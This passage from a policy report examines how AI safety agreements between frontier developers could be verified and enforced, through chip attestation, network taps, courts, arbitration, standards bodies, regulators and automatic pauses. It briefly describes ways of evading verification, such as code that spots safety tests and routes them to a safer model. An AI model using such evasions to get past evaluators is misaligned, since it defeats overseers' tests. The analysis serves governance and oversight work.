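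The facility may also need the same kind of chips that the developer uses. An expert told Baker and colleagues in an interview that emulating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real one. To check most developers, the facility would need to buy a few thousand NVIDIA chips, but to check Google's training it would probably need chips from Google.

### Six layers and how ready they are

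Baker and colleagues arrange their methods in six layers. Each layer groups similar methods that together cover all four subgoals, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Present features are probably breakable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
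| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but nobody has solved the analysis |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings support compute accounting, along with re-run samples | Could be added to existing chips, with sizeable margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff check declarations privately and report falsehoods | Could start soon, but a few loyal accomplices might stay silent |
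| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but staff might lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use already, with uncertain results |

Layers are worth combining because a cheat has to evade all of them. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. But whistleblowing and interviews are not really independent, since both fail if the same few people keep quiet. Companies also can't lawfully use the sixth layer against one another, so an agreement between them would have at most five layers unless a government shared what it knew.

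Other researchers broadly agree that the technical methods aren't ready, but their timetables differ. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of approaches needed years of research, but they hoped governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

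The sources differ most on devices attached to existing machines. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some of them within several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors its activity. Baker and colleagues stress that even with a perfect network tap, verifiers don't yet have a way to tell from the traffic whether the chips ran only the declared job. These views are compatible if building the device takes months but developing a reliable way to interpret its readings takes years.

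They disagree more clearly about confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly because leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and the TEE.fail attack has since supported that view. But Harack and colleagues assume that the parties would inspect and continuously monitor all the hardware, which would make such an attack much harder.

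These groups share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 reports, and Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford one. Their forecasts depend on funding and political will that have been slow to arrive. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the family of devices that includes Scher and Thiergart's secure processor.

### Applying the methods to three rules

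These methods are best suited to enforcing a cap on training compute, because compliance depends on a number. A registry would establish how many chips a developer has, meters and bills would show how heavily the chips were used, and re-running samples of the declared training would show whether it took place. The main difficulty is precision. If the cap is 10^27 operations and the accounts can be wrong by 20 per cent, the parties must either overlook runs of up to 1.2 × 10^27 operations or sometimes accuse an honest developer.

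Signed records could also show that a new model started from an older model's weights or learned from text that another model had written, provided the parties have decided whether such earlier work counts. But a compute cap gradually becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for the same result halved each year. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10^27 operations would today.

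A duty to run a test before deployment looks easier to check at first, because the developer only has to show that something happened and has good reason to keep the proof. It could run the agreed test on a confidential computer or in a jointly trusted data centre, which would issue a certificate listing the model's fingerprint, the test, the date and the result. The chips that serve customers could then attest that they run a model with the same fingerprint. Parts of this already work. Baker and colleagues report that AISI has used confidential computing to run private safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

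A determined developer could still evade the duty. For example, its software could detect safety questions and pass them to a safer model, so the certificate has to cover the surrounding code as well as the weights. Frequent updates would change the fingerprint and require either a new test or a rule on how much a model may change without one. If the duty also covers models that the company uses only internally, the verifier has to find every such model, which again means searching for undeclared work.

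A limit on AI-led AI research is much harder to check. Suppose developers agree not to let a new model direct research into more capable models for 60 days. The research agents themselves may need very little computing power. A thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need 25 chips at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume. Even if a frontier model ran ten times slower, they would need only 250 chips, or 0.25 per cent of a data centre with 100,000. Power meters and compute accounts would not detect such a small share. Recording the traffic would not show whether the developers had complied either, because the results would leave the data centre as ordinary code and documents.

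A stricter rule that banned all use of the model during the 60 days, except for agreed safety tests, would be easier to verify. The developer could keep the weights encrypted so that only certain monitored chips can unlock them. Any other use would then require breaking the chips' security or making an unmonitored copy. Alternatively, the parties could limit experiments. An agent's idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tries it, and large trials appear in compute records. Baker and colleagues mention rules on compute-intensive experiments as one burdensome way to gain time, though such a limit would restrict human researchers just as much.

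### Questions that measurements leave open

Parts of these rules will require human judgement however good the verification tools become. A certificate can show that a model passed a test, but people have to decide whether the test was hard enough to matter. If a re-run doesn't match the original results, someone must work out whether the cause was fraud, a faulty chip or a lost file. People must also decide which of the logged research counts as safety work, since the same experiment may help researchers both control a model and make its successor more capable.

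Deciding who led a piece of research is even harder. Suppose an AI agent proposes 40 changes to a training method, an engineer reads the summaries and picks three, and the agent writes the code and runs the trials. Signed records could establish all of this, but two honest people could still disagree about whether the engineer or the agent led the research.

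## Who decides that a promise was broken and imposes the consequence

Suppose a pacing agreement limits every training run to 10^27 operations, and a custodian's records show that one developer's run used 1.04 × 10^27. The developer replies that a hardware fault forced it to repeat 0.06 × 10^27 of those operations, and that repeated work shouldn't count. All the parties accept that the records are genuine, but the records can't settle whether repeated work counts toward the limit.

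Someone has to interpret the limit, because the agreement may not mention repeated work. That person or body should also hear from the developer, which may have an innocent explanation. The decision will change nothing unless whoever makes it has power over the developer. The International Atomic Energy Agency lacked such power over North Korea when the country broke the agency's seals.

The evaluator who found the breach shouldn't also judge the case, since she would be ruling on her own work. The parties could instead send it to a court, a panel of arbitrators, an industry standards body or a regulator. The ratings below are rough judgements.

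| | Court | Arbitrators | Standards body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a final judgment | Weeks for an emergency order, often a year or more for a final award | Possibly days, if its rules allow | Days with emergency powers, otherwise months or years |
| Expertise | Generalist judges who rely on expert witnesses | The parties can choose specialists | Potentially the best, if it can pay industry salaries | Depends on its budget |
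| Independence | Very high | High, though the parties choose and pay them | Doubtful, if its members fund and govern it | Separate from the companies, but open to lobbying and political pressure |
| Power | Can seize assets and punish disobedience | Covers only those who agreed to arbitrate, and needs a court to enforce an award | Covers only members, unless the law requires membership | Covers every company under the statute, within the statute's limits |

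A court has the power to order employees to testify, whereas an outside evaluator has to rely on their being willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes their account.

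### What a court can award

A court that finds a breach of contract normally orders compensation intended to put the innocent party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. The innocent party has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty.

A developer that sued a rival over a secret training run would find it difficult to prove how much of its loss the run caused. Suppose the run let the rival release a model four months early, and the claimant's revenue then fell by $2 billion. The rival would say that customers left because of lower prices or a better app. The claimant would have to estimate what it would have earned if the rival had kept its promise.

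The loss the agreement was meant to prevent is even harder to price. If the secret run raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $1 billion. But nobody can measure such a small probability, and nearly all the harm would fall on people who never signed the contract and usually couldn't sue under it. If no disaster followed, the court might find no loss.

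Courts occasionally take the gain from a breach instead. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs in breach of a promise of secrecy. The British government couldn't show a financial loss, but in *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000) the House of Lords awarded it the money his publisher still owed him. American law has a similar remedy for some deliberate breaches. Taking the gain would suit a pacing agreement better than ordinary damages because deterrence depends on what a developer gains by cheating. However, judges treat this remedy as exceptional, and they would struggle to value a model whose main use was to help build its successor.

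The parties can avoid some of these problems by writing the sum into the contract. American courts enforce agreed damages if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. They refuse to enforce a penalty, a sum set to frighten the other side into performing. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected a formula that would have paid the claimant more than its loss whether the breach came early or late. A clause that charged $10 billion for any breach, from a late report to a secret training run, would probably fail for the same reason. Developers would do better to scale the damages to the breach, such as $50 million for each 1 per cent by which a run exceeds the limit, and to record how they chose the amount.

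English courts are more willing to enforce a charge fixed in advance for breaking an agreement. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed a free two-hour parking limit by 56 minutes, and the operator charged him £85. His overstay cost the operator nothing, but the Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the sum was not out of all proportion to that interest. Developers could argue that they too have a legitimate interest in one another's restraint, beyond any lost sales. But choosing English law wouldn't exempt an agreement between American companies from American antitrust law.

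An injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, would often be more useful than money. Judges are more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at one London theatre and then accepted a better offer from another. The court forbade her to sing at the second theatre but wouldn't order her to sing at the first. A judge could likewise stop a forbidden training run without supervising anyone's research.

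To get such an order before trial, a claimant in an American federal court must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. The loss is hard to price, which helps the claimant because courts are more likely to treat such harm as irreparable. A company that disobeys the order risks heavy daily fines for contempt of court. But the claimant needs good evidence before the run ends. After that, a judge could still forbid the company to use the model, and someone would have to check that it complied.

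### Arbitration and the Bangladesh Accord

Arbitration lets the parties choose arbitrators who understand AI training and keep trade secrets out of open court. It can also produce an early order quickly. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally makes an order within 15 days of receiving the file. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. For example, a court may refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, so arbitration would not make an unlawful agreement enforceable.

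The best precedent for a safety agreement between rival companies comes from the clothing industry. Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Engineers had seen cracks the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors for foreign buyers had visited some of its factories without reporting that the building was unsafe.

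In May two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with a group of clothing companies. The Accord eventually had about 200 signatories, including H&M, Adidas and Primark, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. It covered factories with 2.5 million workers and bound the companies for five years. It worked like this:

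1. The companies named their supplier factories, and engineers under an independent chief inspector checked the buildings, wiring and fire exits.
2. The inspectors' reports became public, along with a schedule of repairs for each factory.
3. The companies had to require their suppliers to make the repairs and ensure that the suppliers could afford them, for example through loans or better prices.
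4. If a factory refused after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
5. If a company broke its own duties, the unions could complain to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair. The committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could then go to binding arbitration.

The unions used the last step twice. In 2016 they began cases against two global fashion brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their factories remove hazards in time and had not ensured that the factories had the money to do so, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. The steering committee had not reached a decision, so the brands claimed that the cases couldn't proceed, but the arbitrators let them proceed in September 2017. According to the law firm Freshfields, the arbitrators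 also kept the brands' names confidential and limited what the public could learn about the proceedings.

The first brand settled in December 2017 on undisclosed terms. The second settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. IndustriALL reports that $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 went to the unions' fund for supply-chain workers. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the unions said publicly that the two settlements together would ensure repairs at more than 200 factories. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, once the brands had met all the terms.

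The Accord shows that competitors will accept inspectors they don't control and arbitrators who can order them to pay. Both cases settled, so the unions got money for repairs without waiting for a final award, but the arbitrators never ruled on what the companies' main duties required. The two brands' names stayed secret, so their reputations suffered little. An AI agreement should require arbitrators to publish the result, even if they keep the technical evidence confidential.

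The cases also took one to two years to settle. That delay may be acceptable when the remedy is a fire door. In the earlier model of a self-enforcing agreement, with three-month periods, it would use up most or all of the time the parties could tolerate, even with the starting numbers, and that model did not include the time needed to discover the breach.

The unions in the Accord represented the people at risk, which was one of its best features. An agreement among AI developers would lack this. A developer that suspects a rival of breaking the agreement may stay silent because its own conduct is doubtful or because it would rather use the suspicion as an excuse to speed up. Developers could fix this by giving an outside body, such as a public-interest non-profit, the right to bring claims. They would also have to fund that body, since arbitration is expensive. The unions relied on Covington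 & Burling, a large law firm that worked for free.

The Accord also dealt with breaches that were easy to see and cheap to repair. An inspector can see that a fire exit is missing, and the factory can install one, but a developer that carries out a forbidden training run keeps what it learned no matter what it pays. The Accord's strongest sanction fell on factories, which could lose 200 customers at once. Frontier developers have no comparable group of buyers, though they depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power.

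### A standards body on Wall Street's model

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, proposed in July a permanent, US-led Standards Body funded by the industry. The body would set benchmarks for deciding which models count as "Frontier-class" and encourage developers of such models to publish technical details, protect their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them.

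*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body funded mostly by industry, so that it could hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Defining the frontier by benchmarks avoids a weakness of compute limits, which allow more capable models as training methods improve. However, nobody can run benchmarks on a model that doesn't exist yet, so this definition would help little in deciding whether a training run may start.

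Hassabis modeled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can demand documents, fine a brokerage, or expel it. These sanctions are effective because American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses its business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC could review the decision, because private bodies may not use such power without government supervision.

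The AI version has since moved away from this model. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report from The Information that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They dropped that plan when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Authority would set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors, but the reports don't say what it could do to a member that broke its standards.

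Without a law behind it, the Authority would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. It could expel a developer, but the developer would keep selling its models without a certificate. Expulsion might still hurt the developer if large customers, insurers or governments insisted on certified suppliers.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's nuclear plants, knowing that another accident anywhere would damage them all. The Institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The utility that ran the plant replaced its leadership only after the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 and the Institute put further pressure on the utility's board. A private body that knows the industry well can be very useful to a regulator,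 but in this case it couldn't do the regulator's job.

The Authority's founders would also be its most powerful members. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and antitrust law gives the founders a further reason to seek government supervision. Hassabis still supported a standards body in October, saying it could adapt more quickly than regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He is probably right when it comes to writing tests, but punishing a company that fails them requires an authority that the company can't leave.

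### What existing laws allow regulators to do

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in court. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market. It may not cover a model that a developer in California uses only to build its next model.

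California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act doesn't let the state block a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims.

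SB 53 can therefore turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, and then waited only three, the attorney general could sue. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause would presumably have been lawful under this rule.

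The maximum fines differ enormously. If a breach has a 28.8 per cent chance of leading to a penalty, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than about $288,000, which is almost nothing to a frontier developer. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion, which would deter breaches worth up to about €430 million. That might be enough to stop the company from skipping a test, but probably not from committing a breach that would give it a decisive lead.

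California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI argues that the three states' measures have enough in common to serve as the basis for a federal law. Several states can investigate the same conduct, which makes it harder for a company to escape attention, but a few such fines added together would do little to change its financial incentives.

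Consumer-protection law may apply to promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that it could punish signatories of the White House Accord that break their public commitments. The Accord's text includes no such consequence. But the FTC would have to show that a company had misled consumers about something that mattered to them. That would be easier if the company had falsely claimed to have an external auditor than if its controls turned out not to be "robust".

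The FTC also has more power over a company it has already acted against. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order about the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it. Seven years is far too slow for a pacing agreement, but a developer already under an order would have good reason to be careful.

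### Whether the evaluator can block a model

None of the American laws just described lets an official stop a dangerous model before release. Two leading developers have proposed federal laws that would involve the government earlier, but they disagree about how much power it should have.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI didn't finish its evaluation by a deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

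To use invented figures, suppose five developers each release a new model or major update every two months, which makes 30 a year. If CAISI has two teams and each evaluation takes six weeks, it can finish about 17. The other 13 would go on sale without a completed evaluation. This is an old problem, and a developer could make it more likely by submitting several models at once.

Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the agency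 approved it.

Khan finds other weak points in the blueprint. It doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. The annual audits would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, and nobody would rule on disputed redactions from its reports. The federal law would also replace state laws, and if that happened before CAISI had developed its methods, the country would have no workable rules for a time. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says of outside testing in general that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

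Amodei's outline of 30 November would let the government block a model, even one that a company uses only internally. As summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to him, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safety measures required at each. It could stop a model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power. Companies would also have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it.

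An agency that could both find a violation and stop the model would have a great deal of discretion, which an administration could use against a company it disliked. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. At a minimum, the agency should have to give written reasons, hear the company's case within days, and defend its decision before a judge, with the model on hold in the meantime.

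The law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts the view of Luca Righetti, a researcher, with that of others who think the developer should have to provide evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove a model dangerous, and he wants tests clear enough to convince the public. Evaluators can't yet reliably establish that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, so whoever bears the burden will lose many of the close cases. Putting it on the developer makes sense for the most capable models, because the developer holds most of the evidence, but it would sometimes keep a harmless model off the market.

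Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause even if they followed the new rules, and would let states set stricter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Liability would give outsiders a legal claim that they don't have under a contract between developers, but only after they had been harmed.

Congress may not pass anything so strong soon. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, which Democrats may reach with Republican help. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting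 have better prospects. They would help detect broken promises and provide evidence of them, but would leave the power to stop a model to later legislation.

### Who checks the verifier

Whoever decides that a promise was broken relies on someone's account of the facts, and that person may be careless, biased or wrong. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme through a firm that FINRA, a private watchdog, and its predecessor regularly examined. The SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA, received several detailed complaints about him over 16 years and didn't uncover the fraud either. So placing a government agency above a private watchdog doesn't guarantee that either will notice a breach.

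Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a common comparison for Amodei's scheme, let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. An AI agency that relied on developers for its experts and test methods would run a similar risk.

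Financial auditing offers a partial answer. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, re-examines samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks some riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the inspections evidently find problems the audit firms missed.

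A similar body for AI evaluators wouldn't have to repeat every evaluation. Suppose it re-examines a quarter of an evaluator's reports and detects 80 per cent of the serious faults in them. An evaluator would then have a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it signed one false report, and about an 89 per cent chance if it signed ten. If governments licensed private evaluators, as Amodei proposes, an evaluator that was caught could lose its licence. The accused developer should also be able to challenge a finding by asking a second evaluator to examine the same deposited records, because evaluators can wrongly accuse a company as well as wrongly clear one.

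### Developers outside the agreement

A contract binds only those who sign it. If five developers sign and slow down but a sixth does neither, the sixth gains customers and perhaps the lead, and no arbitrator has power over it. Recent declarations have had this gap. In the autumn, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". It commits the companies to permit some independent tests and to shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

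Developers can write the agreement to account for companies that don't join. It could take effect only once every company above a certain capability had joined, or it could let the parties resume work if an outsider came within a stated distance of the frontier. Either rule makes joining safer, but it also lets a single company decide whether the agreement operates. This is a strong argument for a statute, and Amodei makes it himself, warning in a passage quoted by Stanton that the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger everyone.

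A country can apply its law to foreign developers that sell there. The EU already applies its AI Act to American companies that offer models in Europe, and the United States could require Chinese models to pass the same tests as domestic ones. But neither can easily stop a company from training a model in China and using it there, or make people delete weights they have already downloaded. Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese developers have released new models almost every month. In response, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and remote data centres and protect American model weights from theft, so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. The length of any slowdown would depend on how well those restrictions worked.

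The most demanding answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore conclude that an agreement must cover the whole world.

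Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a thousandth of the one in the example at the start of this section and lower than the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor how their owners use them. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, since better training methods could otherwise allow developers to build it without exceeding the limit.

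The coalition would first offer countries that stayed out incentives to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they still refused, it could cut off their supply of chips and chip-making equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans, and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. Under the draft, outsiders have no lawful or practical way to continue those attempts, a result that no contract between companies could achieve.

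Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would give up useful AI systems and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower will find these drawbacks hard to justify. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, in which national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

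Even MIRI's coalition would have trouble judging its own leaders. The agreement's Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each of which would also gather its own evidence about the other. Together they could put enormous pressure on almost any other country. But if one accused the other, no higher authority could impose a verdict on both, and the accuser's main recourse would probably be to threaten to withdraw from the agreement.

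## Consequences that take effect automatically

A body that finds a breach may lack power over the party responsible, or may have that power but prefer not to use it. The parties can rely less on the body's willingness to act if they agree in advance on a self-executing consequence, one that follows from a specified finding or signal without anyone having to decide to impose it.

Self-executing consequences are easily confused with automatic checks and self-enforcing agreements. In the case of the developer whose training run used 1.04 × 10^27 operations under a limit of 10^27, the custodian's software might compare the logged total with the limit every night and report the excess. That is an automatic check, and it need not trigger any consequence. If an arbitrator then confirms the breach and $1 billion of the developer's money goes straight to a fund, the payment is a self-executing consequence,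 even though a person made the finding. If developers stay under the limit because they expect rivals to respond to a breach with larger runs of their own, the agreement is self-enforcing in Telser's sense, perhaps without any software.

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) uses "self-enforcing mechanism" for a chip that halts when its licence expires. In this report's terms, the halt is self-executing. It doesn't make the owner want to comply, and an owner with a stock of unlicensed chips may still profit from a breach. But a penalty certain to follow discovery makes cheating less profitable, so it can help make an agreement self-enforcing.

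The table sets out four designs.

| | Common auditor | Forfeited deposit | Lapsing permission | Chip that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One party's model fails an agreed test | A party breaks a stated rule | The permission reaches its end date without new proof | A job falls outside the agreed rules |
| Signal | The auditor's notice to all parties | A signed finding of breach | A missing certificate | The chip's own measurements |
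| Action | Every party pauses similar work | The money goes to a named fund | Chips stop or slow down | The job doesn't run |
| Appeal | A second test during the pause | An arbitrator, before the money leaves | A grace period and fresh proof | A special licence or a change of rules |

### A failed test that pauses every party

Under the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing, each developer promises in advance to stop similar work when the auditor reports a failed test. Nobody votes on the pause, so a powerful developer can't persuade its rivals to overlook the failure. The obligation to pause takes effect automatically, but each developer still has to stop its own machines. If one carries on, the others must detect and prove the breach as they would any other.

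The developers could instead instruct their cloud providers to suspend certain clusters when they receive the auditor's signed notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud providers can already suspend accounts or restrict access to chips, but they have no control over machines that a developer owns.

A developer that disputes the result needs a quick appeal, such as a repeat of the test by a second evaluator within ten days. Everyone would stay paused in the meantime. The wait would be less disruptive if developers followed advice relayed by Alaga and Schuett to plan other uses for idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

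An automatic pause can also change how people behave before it starts. On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that some investors had rushed to sell as a halt approached. A developer that expects a rival's model to fail a test and trigger a pause might likewise rush to finish its own training run or release a model early. The agreement could discourage this by applying the pause to every model that was unfinished or unreleased when the test began.

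### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 5 per cent of checks concern a real breach, and the test catches 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant cases. On average, out of 1,000 checks, 50 concern a breach and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 compliant cases. Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms, or about 49 per cent, are correct.

If consequences take effect only when two independent tests both raise an alarm, the chance of catching a breach falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The chance of wrongly flagging a compliant case falls by a much larger proportion, to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The table shows these results and two variations.

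| | One alarm | Two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught, out of 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Compliant cases flagged, out of 950 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49% | 94% |
| The same share if only 1% of checks concern a breach | 15% | 77% |
| Chance of at least one needless joint pause in a year, with six honest developers and four checks each | 71% | 6% |

The better an agreement deters breaches, the rarer they become, and the larger the share of alarms that are false. An automatic consequence that seemed reasonable in the first year could be punishing honest companies most of the time by the third.

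How much a second alarm helps also depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second test, such as a faulty log that both rely on. Together, the tests would then wrongly flag about 2.6 per cent of compliant cases instead of 0.25 per cent, and only about 62 per cent of double alarms would be correct. A second evaluator who reads the same records with the same software may therefore add little. A power meter or a cloud provider's bill would be a better source for the second alarm.

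The parties can attach different consequences to a first and second alarm. The first could trigger something minor and reversible, such as copying the records and holding the suspect run for three days while a second test takes place. A joint pause or a forfeited deposit would follow only if the second test also raised an alarm. An evaluator should still look at the alarms that the second test fails to confirm, since with the original numbers about one in 11 of them is a real breach.

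### Money deposited in advance

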